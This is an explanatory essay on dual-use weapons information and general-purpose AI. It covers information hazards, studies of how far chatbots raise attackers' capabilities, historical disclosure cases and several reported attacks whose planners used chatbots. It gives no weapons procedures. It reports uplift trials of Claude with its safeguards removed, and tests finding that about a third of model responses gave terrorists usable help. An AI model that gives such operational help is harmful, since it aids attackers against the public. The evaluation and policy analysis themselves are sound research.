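# Dual-use information in general-purpose AI: public weapons knowledge, the evidence of risk, and the options for restricting it

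## What is dual-use information, and what is new about general-purpose AI?

Dual-use information serves legitimate purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) gives an example from chemistry, where a system that makes synthesis easier may help produce medicines and may equally help produce poisons. Governments, journals and laboratories had to decide how to handle such information long before today's AI existed. The question has become more pressing with general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which can handle many kinds of task. They can gather, explain and tailor technical information for anyone who asks, whether a nurse, a safety engineer or someone planning an attack. Researchers disagree about how much easier this makes an attack, and companies and governments have not settled how to restrict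 dangerous information without shutting out people who need it for their work.

Dual-use information differs from secret information, illegal content and ordinary facts. A government restricts secret information, such as the design of a nuclear warhead, to a small circle of cleared people, whereas most dual-use information is already in textbooks, journals and manuals, and nobody can make it secret again. Illegal content, such as images of child sexual abuse, has no legitimate public use to protect, and the law in most countries forbids people to hold or share it. Ordinary facts become harmful only through somebody's intent. An attacker can read a concert hall's opening hours, but a rule against publishing them would be absurd because concertgoers need them. The border between ordinary facts and dual-use information is not sharp, since many facts about one building, sorted into a plan, come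 closer to dual-use information than any of them does alone.

The wording of a question rarely shows how the asker intends to use the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives the example of a user who asks a model to explain the key weaknesses of national strategies against biological threats. A teacher, an emergency planner or an attacker might ask this in the same words. This is one reason to base controls on risk rather than on scientific field or vocabulary, as *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends. For example, a filter that blocked every question containing the word "virus" would mostly block biologists and doctors.

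### Information hazards

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *Information Hazards* (2011) defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information, which also does harm. It is much broader than dual-use information, and Bostrom's catalogue includes trade secrets, blackmail and spoilers.

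Some of Bostrom's categories apply directly to weapons. A data hazard lies in specific detail, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb. An idea hazard needs no such detail. For example, the general idea that a fission reaction could drive a bomb may be enough for a skilled team to work out the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points out an especially potent way of doing harm among the countless possibilities, which saves an adversary the search. Bostrom therefore thought it a mistake to assume that an idea already in the public domain can do no further harm. He also described an enemy hazard, in which information strengthens someone who already means harm. His example is a burglar who knows where a family keeps its money and when it will be home, even though the family's schedule is neither technical nor dangerous in itself.

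People who borrow Bostrom's term "information hazard" often leave out two of his cautions. The first is that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire, because an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable. The second is that he set out only to catalogue the harms of information, without weighing them against its benefits, so calling something an information hazard is not in itself a reason to restrict it.

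### What a model does that a search engine does not

People who use a library or a search engine have to choose among the sources, reconcile them where they disagree and decide which parts apply. A general-purpose AI model can do much of this for them. For example, an amateur gardener who searches for why her tomato plants are wilting may find a dozen pages on a dozen causes. With a model, she can describe the soil, the weather and her watering, add a photograph, and receive one answer that draws on many sources and fits her garden. She can also ask what an unfamiliar word means, or report that the first remedy failed and get a new diagnosis. If she has misread the instructions, the model's reply may correct the mistake. But the model may also give a wrong answer in a confident tone, and a beginner will find it hard to recognize the error.

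The same abilities can help with harmful projects. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models can combine and interpret complex information already on the internet and tailor advice to a specific malicious activity, so users need less expertise. Some can troubleshoot in real time over video and audio. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the information its testers got from four chatbots was not new, but that the chatbots assembled it into plans within hours rather than weeks or months.

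Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and that written instructions do not fully convey. A baker, for example, knows by feel when to stop kneading, which a recipe cannot fully teach. Books and web pages have always conveyed tacit knowledge poorly, and this has protected against misuse of published science. Bengio and colleagues conclude that models can now supply some of it. Their main example is a test in which OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. However, troubleshooting is the part of laboratory skill that is easiest to put into words, so a high score does not establish whether a beginner with the right advice could carry out the work by hand.

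### Venues, explosives and biological agents

How much this matters depends on what an attacker lacks, and people who attack public venues seldom lack technical knowledge. The security association ASIS International, summarising Europol's *European Union Terrorism Situation and Trend Report (EU TE-SAT) 2026* (2026), lists 45 completed, failed or foiled attacks in the European Union in 2025. Fifteen were stabbings, 11 bombings, seven arsons and five shootings. Most involved people acting alone or in small, self-started cells, using simple methods. Such attackers mostly need ordinary information about places and times.

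Better planning may still make a plot more likely to succeed. The Institute for Economics & Peace, in its *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026), found that authorities foiled 97% of terrorist plots involving a minor between 2022 and 2025, compared with 68% of plots involving only adults, and linked the gap partly to poorer planning by minors. If that is right, a tool that helps an isolated and incompetent person plan could matter even for attacks that require no expertise. The figures are not enough to establish that such a tool matters, because minors differ from adults in many ways besides planning.

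Conventional attacks are common, and most kill few people. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* counts 5,582 deaths in 2,944 attacks worldwide in 2025, or about two deaths per attack. The shooting at Bondi Beach in Australia killed 15 people, and a vehicle attack in the United States killed 14. The deadliest attack of the year killed 120 soldiers in Burkina Faso. In 2023, a single attack killed more than 1,000 people. Organisation seems to matter more than information in the deadliest attacks. The index links all 20 of the deadliest attacks of 2025 to armed groups in sub-Saharan Africa, which have fighters, weapons and territory to operate from.

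Attacks with explosives are harder to carry out, because they require technical knowledge and materials that many governments control, and mistakes can injure the maker. Even so, bombing has long been the most frequent form of terrorism. Luo and Qi (2022), in *The Tendency of Terrorist Organizations to Explosive Attacks*, counted 88,255 bombings and explosions among 181,691 attacks recorded from 1970 to 2017, which is 48.57% and about twice the number of armed assaults, the next most common type. Their statistical analysis of 1,825 groups suggests that groups take up bombing partly by learning from earlier groups. So this knowledge was spreading well before chatbots, though largely among people who had an organisation to learn from. A model that answers follow-up questions might give someone acting alone some of what an organisation would have taught them.

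Terrorist attacks on venues also often involve explosives. *Terrorist Attacks against Concerts and Festivals* identifies 146 attacks from 1970 to 2019, most commonly bombings. *Terrorist Attacks against Sports Venues* finds 74 attacks over the same period, 65 of them bombings. Both totals are small compared with the more than 200,000 incidents in the database for those years.

With biological agents, knowing what to do is less of an obstacle than doing it. The laboratory work is long, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, some experts consider acquiring equipment, obtaining regulated materials and carrying out complex procedures to be serious obstacles for a novice. The historical record is consistent with this. Tin, Sabeti and Ciottone (2022), in *Bioterrorism*, found 33 terrorist attacks with biological agents between 1970 and 2019, which caused nine deaths and 806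 injuries and made up 0.02% of all terrorist attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (2017) draws on a different list of 42 bioterrorism incidents between 1972 and 2014, of which only the contaminated letters of 2001 in the United States caused deaths, killing five people.

Counts of biological incidents vary with what a dataset includes, and some datasets include hoaxes, threats and attempts that hurt nobody. *A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear* weapons by non-state actors gives 123 events involving biological agents from 1990 to 2020, nearly four times as many as Tin and colleagues counted, and over a shorter period. Chemical attacks, which experts often discuss together with biological ones, have been the more frequent of the two but far less deadly than bombings. *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021* records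 353 incidents and 44 deaths. An older medical review, *Terrorist bombing* (2006), put the harm from bombings orders of magnitude above the harm from chemical or biological incidents, and the later counts do not overturn that.

Nine deaths in fifty years is not a reliable forecast, because the figure reflects the skills and tools people had at the time, and AI might change those. Some biological agents also spread from person to person, so unlike a bomb, they could do harm far from where they were released. Tin and colleagues found that bioterrorist attacks are rare, but still judged that they could cause mass injuries unmatched by conventional weapons. When the worst outcome is that large, even a small rise in the chance of success matters, but it would be very hard to detect in a record with so few cases.

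### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much better, faster or more reliably a person does a task with a model than with the other resources they have. The baseline is what the same person could do without the model, usually with ordinary internet access. Suppose 40 of 100 beginners can repair a bicycle's gears using the internet, and 55 of a similar 100 succeed when they also have a model. The baseline is 40% and the uplift is 15 percentage points. Even a model that explained gears perfectly would give no uplift in success to people who could all have repaired them anyway, though it might help them finish faster.

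The baseline differs across the three threats. Someone with a web browser can already find most of what an attack on a venue requires, so AI would probably save them time and improve their plan. In biological work, a novice, meaning a study participant with little or no practical experience of the task, starts from a much lower baseline. This leaves more room for uplift, provided that instructions can replace some of the missing practice. Explosives fall somewhere in between, and an attacker with a good explanation still lacks the controlled materials.

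### Hosted and open-weight models

The effect of a model also depends on who controls it. A hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is available only through a company's service. The company can monitor how people use the model, change or withdraw it, and add safeguards, which are measures to keep it from giving harmful help. With an open-weight model, such as R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers the model uses to turn a question into an answer. Anyone can download the model, run it on their own machine and alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

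Open-weight models are also close behind the best closed models. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the gap at less than one year on prominent tests. By August, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* described it as only several months. If the gap stays that short, models outside any company's control will probably soon be able to explain whatever hosted models can explain today.

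### A cautious position on biological and chemical risk

Bengio and colleagues report that models can provide detailed information relevant to biological and chemical weapons, and that models match or exceed experts on many tests of such knowledge. They find substantial uncertainty, though, about how this affects the risk in practice. Earlier uplift studies found no effect or a small one, generally too small to distinguish from chance. Those studies had few participants, who may not have resembled real attackers, and used models that were soon surpassed. A more recent study found that models without the relevant safeguards gave substantial help beyond the internet alone on stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues want larger studies before they treat that result as confirmed.

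Such studies are hard to run. A realistic experiment could breach national security law or the treaties that ban these weapons, and its published results could be an information hazard. Researchers therefore often measure performance on harmless substitutes, such as growing low-risk bacteria. Much of the other evidence is classified, and chemical weapons have received less study than biological ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* leaves open whether existing tests overstate or understate the danger, and whether models mainly make skilled people more efficient or bring the work within reach of beginners. In 2025, several major developers could not rule out that their new models would help an inexperienced person develop a biological weapon, so they released them with additional safeguards.

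## If the information is already public, what can a model add?

A common argument against restricting what models tell people about weapons is that a motivated person can already find the information in libraries and on the internet, so a model that repeats it adds no risk. If that is right, a company that trains its model to refuse such questions hinders chemists and novelists without stopping any attackers.

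In January 2024 the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had set up to advise it, concluded that language models did not significantly raise the risk of someone creating a biological weapon, because they offered nothing that wasn't already on the internet. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) reached much the same conclusion at the end of that year. It relied on the early uplift studies, none of which had shown that using a model gave a statistically significant advantage over using the internet alone. The paper added that getting information is an early step towards an attack, which also requires materials, skilled laboratory work and release of the agent.

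This view has since weakened. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) described growing evidence that general-purpose models were lowering some barriers for both novices and experts. Later that year, Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reported trials in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a hypothetical biological weapon. Some had only the internet, and others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefence experts graded the plans, and those written with the newest models scored much higher and contained far fewer critical failures. Anthropic was testing its own product, and a written plan is far from a working weapon. But both groups had access to the same public information, so they should have done about equally well if the argument were sound.

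One step in the argument must therefore be weaker than it looks, at least for biology. People were already debating which one decades before chatbots were available.

### Public but scattered: the *Progressive* case

In February 1979 the American magazine *The Progressive* sent the Department of Energy a draft article by the freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works, and asked officials to check its accuracy. The officials replied that a significant portion was secret by law, and offered to help rewrite those passages so that the rest could be published. The magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that official secrecy about nuclear weapons was oppressive and ineffective. The magazine declined the offer, and in March the government went to court.

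The magazine relied on the public-availability argument. It said that Morland's article contained only data that any diligent seeker could find, and that other countries either had the data or could get it. The government answered that facts from public sources can become dangerous once someone combines them, and that in any case nobody had published the core of the article before.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), U.S. District Judge Robert Warren sided with the government and barred the magazine from publishing the disputed passages while the case continued. He found that the article contained concepts he could not find in public sources. He also addressed the information that was public, writing that Morland had needed enough expertise to recognise what was relevant, and had had to ask the right questions or make good guesses. Warren doubted that the result was a do-it-yourself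 guide, since building a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and a team of talented scientists. But he thought the article might help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". His example of a blind alley was an elementary oversight by French physicists working on chain reactions in the late 1930s, which no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

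The defendants also argued that other countries would get the bomb sooner or later. Warren accepted that this might be true, but thought that time could matter a great deal with weapons of mass annihilation. He noted that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some 26 years after the first American test, which cast doubt on the claim that the information was easy to obtain. The deciding factor for him was a "disparity of risk". Wrongly ruling against the magazine would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly ruling in its favor might help bring about a nuclear war.

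By June the defendants had presented new evidence that the secret was already public. Two government documents containing the key concepts had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years because of a declassification error, and newspapers and magazines had since printed parts of the story. Warren refused to lift the ban in the U.S. District Court's second ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979). He held that the error had not legally put the documents in the public domain, and admitted that he could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read them. He found the press articles speculative and general, and saw a marked difference between setting out the few concepts that matter and mentioning many that may or may not matter.

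According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, the ban ended after other newspapers published the information and the government abandoned the case, and Morland's article appeared in November 1979. The courts therefore never settled the legal question, and trying to suppress the article brought it far more attention than it would otherwise have had.

The case is useful to the debate about AI mainly because it shows that information can be public and still take expertise to put together. *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the magazine's own account, reproduces the opinion of technical experts on its side that many competent scientists could probably work out the basic idea from public documents and reasoning. That may well have been true, but the claim covered only competent scientists. Warren replied that selecting and assembling the material is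 itself a contribution, and a general-purpose model can now do much of that work for someone who is not a scientist. However, he was worried about governments that already had laboratories and factories. He did not think a better explanation would get a lone amateur anywhere near a hydrogen bomb, and chatbots do not change that.

### Public and easy to find: the 1997 report on bombs

The claim that the information is already public is much stronger for conventional explosives. After the bombings of the World Trade Center in 1993 and a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995, Congress ordered the attorney general to find out how easily people could get bombmaking instructions, whether criminals used them, and what the law could do about it. The Department of Justice reported its findings in the *Report on the Availability of Bombmaking Information* (1997).

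A committee of government lawyers and investigators searched libraries, catalogues, the internet and old case files, and concluded that anyone who wanted detailed instructions could easily obtain them. A cursory search of the Library of Congress alone found at least 50 publications largely devoted to the subject. Some came from underground presses, but others were manuals for soldiers, farmers and engineers, who had legitimate uses for the same information.

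The Department of Justice accepted that the information was public and easy to find, but still thought that it helped attackers. In a number of criminal cases, investigators had found such literature in the possession of the people involved, and the department treated this as circumstantial evidence that they had relied on it. It also expected published instructions to keep playing a significant role in future attacks.

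The 1997 report has evidence that bombers used manuals, but it does not measure how much the manuals helped them, which would now be called uplift. Possession of a manual does not prove use, as the department acknowledged for some of its cases. The committee also had no comparison group. A bomber who owned one manual might have managed just as well with another, or with advice from an acquaintance, and the committee could not tell from the files how many attacks would have failed without any printed instructions.

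The department based its legal conclusion on how available the information already was. The First Amendment to the US Constitution, which protects free speech, gave the government little room to ban general publication of lawfully obtained information, even dangerous information. The department therefore supported a narrower law that would punish people who spread instructions either intending that someone use them for a crime or knowing that a particular recipient planned to. A version of the proposal became law in 1999. The Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* credits the department's report with helping it pass after free-speech concerns had delayed it over three Congresses. Lawmakers thus stopped trying to control the information itself and focused on the purposes of the people sharing it. This approach does not transfer neatly to models, partly because a model seldom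 has reliable evidence of purpose.

### What a search costs

People have different amounts of motivation, and searching uses it up. The second step in the argument, that a motivated person can find the information, treats motivation as something a person either has or lacks. A search takes time, and it requires enough expertise to understand the results and enough judgement to throw out the wrong ones. It may also bring the searcher into contact with other people.

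Models most obviously help by saving time, as GAO's testers found even though the information they got was not new. A shorter project is easier to finish before the person loses interest, and it gives relatives, colleagues and the police fewer chances to notice.

Expertise matters most in the sciences. Much of the virology literature is public, but AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* describes it as so full of jargon that most outsiders can understand little of it. Even training in a neighbouring field may not be enough. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a PhD in neuroscience recounts looking up a half-remembered protein in a free public database and being confused by the codes and scores it returned. Claude could explain the terms, but the journalist thought that, without more expertise, learning enough to use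 the answer would still be exhausting. So a model can greatly reduce the effort a non-expert needs to use public information, but not eliminate it.

People also have to work out which sources to believe. Anthropic's reply to sceptics relies heavily on this point, arguing that the internet is full of contradictory and misleading information and that a website cannot help when something goes wrong halfway through. An expert can spot a bad source at a glance, but a beginner may find out only after a failed attempt. A good model filters out some bad information, though it also makes errors. Whether it helps therefore depends on how often it is wrong compared with the sources the person would otherwise have trusted. Models have become more accurate relative to those sources as they have improved.

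People who argue that a model adds little to public information most often overlook that seeking expertise exposes a person to others. Someone who wants hands-on skill with the most dangerous pathogens ordinarily has to go through an institution's security clearances, special training and medical checks first. Anyone who asks a specialist for advice has to explain why. A model can replace some of the teaching that institutions and specialists provide without their screening, at least if it runs on the user's own computer. If a company hosts the model, the company can see the user's questions. Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, point out that using such a service may give the authorities advance warning of an attack, or evidence after it.

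These three are among the more careful sceptics writing now, and their case is narrower than the one from 2024. They accept that models speed up research on targets and methods, but argue that recent cases show gains in efficiency and no new abilities, and that terrorists have generally preferred cheap, simple, reliable tools to cutting-edge ones. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* similarly predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". This seems right about terrorist organisations so far, but gains in efficiency are harder to distinguish from new abilities when the user is an individual. Saving a fortnight may only be convenient for a patient engineer, but it may determine whether someone who would have given up after two evenings forms a plan at all.

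Models can also provide more than a web search would. The non-profit Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models with almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses, and judged that around a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a person could easily find online.

### The debate over tacit knowledge

Someone with complete, correct and readable instructions may still be unable to follow them. The sceptics' best evidence concerns tacit knowledge.

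Kenney's *Beyond the Internet* (2010) distinguished *techne*, the abstract technical knowledge ("know-what") that a manual can hold, from *mētis*, the practical knowledge ("know-how") that people gain from experience and adapt to their situation. Kenney argued against the then-common belief that the internet could replace a training camp. He found that militants could share plenty of techne online, but that the internet was not much use for spreading mētis, which was one likely reason al-Qaeda and similar groups had not used it more for training. Kenney was writing about documents. Unlike a manual, a model can sometimes explain a reader's mistake, so his distinction applies to AI better than his conclusion does.

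The most frequently cited case is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese apocalyptic cult that tried to make biological and chemical weapons in the 1990s. Peter Bergen notes in the CTC Sentinel (2026) that the cult recruited scientists and had access to hundreds of millions of dollars. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the weapons programmes in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with help from former insiders. The biological attacks apparently harmed nobody. The chemical programme produced a nerve agent, and its two main attacks, in 1994 and 1995, killed 20 people, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011).

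Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, explained the difference partly by tacit knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," he said when presenting the study. By contrast, he said, someone with the right training in chemistry can work from a recipe. The cult's chief biologist had trained on viruses and lacked practice with bacteria. If a doctoral-level scientist with money and staff could fail for lack of practice in a neighbouring specialty, a novice with a chatbot would seem unlikely to succeed.

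Aum's failure had many causes, however, and we can't test whether removing one would have changed the outcome. In *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the same research, calls the failure overdetermined: had the cult cleared any one obstacle, others would probably have stopped it. He blames the cult's bungling as much as the inherent difficulty of the task. The leaders had short attention spans and little patience with technical problems. According to CNAS, they also exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder and shelved the work several times because they feared the police. A model's advice might have helped with some of the technical mistakes, but it would not have stopped the leaders from exaggerating their progress or fearing the police. Bleek warns against generalising from such an odd group. He is also uneasy about how Aum kept trying after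 each failure, because a more competent organisation with the same persistence might have learned more.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) reject this reasoning. They think tacit knowledge is overrated as a barrier, and that safety assessments relying on this barrier create a false sense of security.

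The blog post *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), from the University of Virginia, explains Brent and McKelvey's argument about tacit knowledge. The idea goes back to the economist Friedrich Hayek, who used it for the local understanding that buyers and sellers act on but cannot fully put into words, and to Michael Polanyi, who applied it to the craft and traditions of science. Brent and McKelvey define tacit knowledge as knowledge that matters to a technical project and that people cannot easily articulate, so any piece of it that somebody does articulate is no longer tacit. They then break practical skill down into separate capabilities, such as choosing between alternatives or working out why a step failed, and argue that a model can give useful guidance on each in words.

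The paper's main historical example is a Norwegian extremist with no formal scientific training who taught himself difficult technical work from online sources. Written instructions alone were not enough, and the paper argues that his persistence, adaptability and problem-solving took the place of an apprenticeship. It also reports questioning three models from 2024 about a test case in virology and judges their guidance accurate.

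This argument depends partly on how it defines tacit knowledge. If whatever can be put into words stops counting as tacit, words will inevitably seem able to replace tacit knowledge. The definition does not establish how much skill a learner would still lack after a good explainer had said everything there is to say, which is the practical question. The Norwegian is also a single case, chosen because he succeeded. People who tried to teach themselves and failed leave fewer records, and Danzig's contrast between chemistry and bacteriology is a reason to doubt that success in one field predicts success in the other. In the dialogues, a model produces accurate text, but the dispute is over what a beginner can do with it.

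People who cite the Norwegian case do not always notice that it also suggests a limit on what a model can add, because the man did without a chatbot. If a sufficiently stubborn person can teach himself from the internet, such people can do more unaided than sceptics of self-teaching supposed, and a model has less to add for them. It might matter for less persistent people, who would have given up after a few unexplained failures. In a 2024 pilot by Anthropic, with only eight participants, people using Claude did no better on basic laboratory tasks than those with only the internet, but everyone did surprisingly well. The company took this as a hint that tacit knowledge may be less of a bottleneck than many believe. It is equally a hint that people may not need the model for simple tasks.

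Test designers have tried to measure the part of practical skill that can be put into words. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* distinguishes tests of textbook knowledge from the virology troubleshooting test mentioned earlier, whose questions target know-how relevant to practical work. Epoch AI considers the troubleshooting test substantially more informative about real risk. Models now beat most experts on it, which suggests that much supposedly tacit knowledge had simply not been written down, or had been written down where few people looked. However, the test does not measure manual skill or the ability to judge by eye.

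### A calculation with invented numbers

The last step in the argument, that repeating public information adds no risk, can be examined with simple arithmetic. Imagine 1,000 people who intend to carry out some difficult attack. To succeed, each has to understand what to do, then get the materials, then do the work. Suppose that half of them pass the information stage, that 10% of those obtain the materials, and that 10% of those carry out the work successfully. The number who succeed is

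1,000 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 5.

If everybody has a model that supplies perfect information but no other help, all 1,000 pass the first stage, the pass rates at the other stages stay the same, and 10 people succeed. If the model also helps them while they work,raising the pass rate at the execution stage from 10% to 20%, 20 people succeed.

| | Information | Materials | Execution | Successes per 1,000 |
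|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 50% | 10% | 10% | 5 |
| Perfect information | 100% | 10% | 10% | 10 |
| Perfect information and help with execution | 100% | 10% | 20% | 20 |

These numbers are made up, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show why the gain from better information is limited. Perfect information can at most double the total, because half the people were already getting through that stage. The public-availability argument is right that there is less to gain where nearly everyone already passes. If 95% of would-be attackers can find what they need, which may be realistic for attacks that require only ordinary facts about a place, perfect information raises the number of successes by about 5%.

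A model has much more room to help at the execution stage. Only 10% pass it, so help there could in principle multiply the total by ten. A model's ability to troubleshoot therefore matters more than its ability to recite facts, and the dispute over tacit knowledge is about how much a model can raise that 10%. Controls on materials remain valuable however good models become, because halving the share of people who get the materials halves the total in every row of the table.

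Multiplying the stages together assumes that they are independent, and they are not. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, a set of test questions about hazardous knowledge, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) answer the objection that materials and equipment are the "true" bottleneck. They argue that some knowledge also helps people get past that bottleneck, and that laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease it in the future. In the example, if a model raised the materials figure from 10% to 15% as a side effect, the total would rise from 20 to 30.

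Dependence between the stages can also reduce the model's effect. The 500 people who pass the information stage only because of the model are probably less capable, on average, than the 500 who pass without it. If just 5% of those who needed the model get through each later stage, they add about one success instead of five, and perfect information raises the total from 5 to roughly 6. This is one of the better arguments available to sceptics, though they seldom make it.

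The calculation also allows each person only one attempt, whereas Aum made many. Someone with a 10% chance of success on each attempt has about a 27% chance over three, if the attempts are independent, so a model that only shortened the time between attempts could raise the number of successes without improving anyone's skill. More attempts also mean more chances to be caught or hurt, which the table also leaves out. It also counts all successes equally, regardless of their size. Li and colleagues note that knowledge of more dangerous methods can increase the expected harm even when the obstacles to using them remain.

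The calculation's largest omission is probably that it fixes the number of people who try at 1,000. If a model makes a difficult attack look feasible, more people may try. Doubling their number, with perfect information and no other help, would produce 20 successes, as many as doubling the success rate at execution. Peppin and colleagues cite estimates that only about 30,000 people in the world have the skills and access to materials that a biological attack requires. Brent and McKelvey mainly fear that models will enlarge the group of people able to do such work. If people who intend harm are rare but spread throughout the population, a larger group will include more of them.

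It is less clear whether they would choose this kind of attack. Bergen compares two cases. In 2016, a man with no training from any terrorist group shot and killed 49 people at a nightclub in Orlando. The contaminated letters of 2001 killed five, and the FBI held responsible a US government scientist who was among the country's leading specialists in biological weapons. As long as simple methods remain so much more dependable, many people who want to kill will have little reason to attempt difficult ones, even with extensive expert help from a model.

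## How have people planning attacks used chatbots?

DW, the German broadcaster, reports that groups such as the Islamic State and al-Qaeda had mainly used AI to produce propaganda, such as videos, memes and podcasts, but that this is changing. Broekaert and Webber (2025), in *AI Use in Terrorist Plots and Attacks Surges in 2025*, found a notable rise that year in cases where extremists used AI tools to research and prepare attacks. According to the summary in Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026), the plotters used the tools to learn faster, visualise scenarios and get step-by-step guidance.

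The public evidence consists of collections of cases, police and court records for some of them, and one set of interviews with former members of an armed group. This evidence leaves little doubt that some attackers use chatbots, but it is much weaker on whether the chatbots made their attacks more likely or deadlier.

### Two collections of cases

In October 2026, three researchers at the International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research institute in The Hague, published *"Tell me how to make a bomb"*, an analysis of twelve violent plots in which people had used AI chatbots. It concentrates on Europe and North America, where ICCT has identified at least eleven such plots since the beginning of 2025. The analysis covers operational use, meaning use in preparing or carrying out violence, and excludes the many militants and sympathisers who use AI only to make or spread propaganda.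 It includes plots that the police stopped, so some cases may not have hurt anyone.

Tech Against Terrorism, the non-profit that also tests how models respond to terrorist requests, keeps a larger list. In *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (July 2026), the group counted more than 30 public cases in which AI had served as an "operational assistant". The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The list covers mass violence as well as terrorism and violent extremism, so it can include attackers with no political cause.

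The two totals differ mainly because the organisations were counting different things. Adding them together could count some plots twice, since the same plot can appear in both. Both organisations depend on what investigators choose to release. *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?*, a longer version of DW's reporting, says it is hard to know how attackers used AI because security agencies withhold the details. Public records typically show that a suspect asked a chatbot about weapons, but not what the chatbot answered or whether the suspect followed its advice.

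### Why a linked death is not a caused death

The tracker counts a death as linked to AI if the attacker used an AI tool for help with the attack. Saying that AI caused the death is a much stronger claim, because it means the victim would have lived if the attacker had not had the tool. Suppose a man asks a chatbot when a concert hall opens, and then kills five people there with a gun he already owned. All five deaths are linked to AI, but the chatbot probably caused none of them, because he could have found the opening hours on the hall's website.

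In other cases, an attack might have gone ahead without the chatbot but killed three people instead of five, or happened a month later, after the police had become suspicious. Estimating how many of the 70 deaths AI caused would require judging what would have happened in each attack without the chatbot, and the public details are rarely good enough for that.

Journalists can easily lose the distinction when they repeat the number. The Czech news site Novinky.cz ran the headline *S plánováním útoků pomáhala AI. Potvrzeno přes 70 mrtvých* ("AI helped plan attacks. Over 70 dead confirmed"). But the article's introduction attributes the connection between the deaths and AI to Tech Against Terrorism.

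If AI had caused all 70 linked deaths, and all of them had occurred in 2025, they would equal about 1.3% of that year's deaths in the *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. The comparison is rough because the tracker includes violence that the index does not, and can only include cases that became public. But it suggests that chatbots have not yet had a large visible effect on how many people terrorists kill.

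### Six cases

In January 2025, a serving US soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. ASIS International reports that, according to investigation logs, he had used ChatGPT to look for guidance on explosives and on evading the police. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, said at the time that its model had given him publicly available information along with warnings. There is good evidence that he asked, but it is less likely that the answers mattered much, since he had years of military training and the explosion killed nobody. The only person who died was the soldier, who shot himself just before the blast. A tracker that included the case could correctly record one linked death, even though advice about explosives did not cause it.

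That May, a man blew up a car outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four other people. In a court filing against an alleged accomplice, the FBI stated that the bomber had used an AI chat application to research explosives. The filing also accused the accomplice of sending him materials and staying at the bomber's house while the two experimented. The alleged accomplice died in custody before any trial, so no court tested these claims. If they are true, the chatbot was only one of the bomber's sources of help, and he also had a partner who could get him supplies and work beside him, which a chatbot could not do.

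Three days after the Palm Springs bombing, a 16-year-old stabbed three girls at a school in Pirkkala, Finland. All three survived. ASIS International, citing an analysis from the Global Network on Extremism and Technology, reports that he had spent months using a chatbot to refine a manifesto and an operational plan. A knife attack requires no technical instruction, so any effect the chatbot had was more likely to come from the months of planning than from a particular fact. Writing the plan with a chatbot may have kept him committed to it, but he might have used notebooks instead, and it is impossible to tell which from the record of what he typed.

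The attack near the Red Fort in Delhi in November 2025 was far deadlier, killing more than a dozen people. McElroy (2026), in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks*, reports Tech Against Terrorism's finding that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda had used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the explosion. Of the six cases, this one comes closest to connecting technical advice with many deaths. However, the finding comes from a monitoring group, not a court. The cell's alleged members also included several doctors, who would have been better able than most people to understand technical sources without help.

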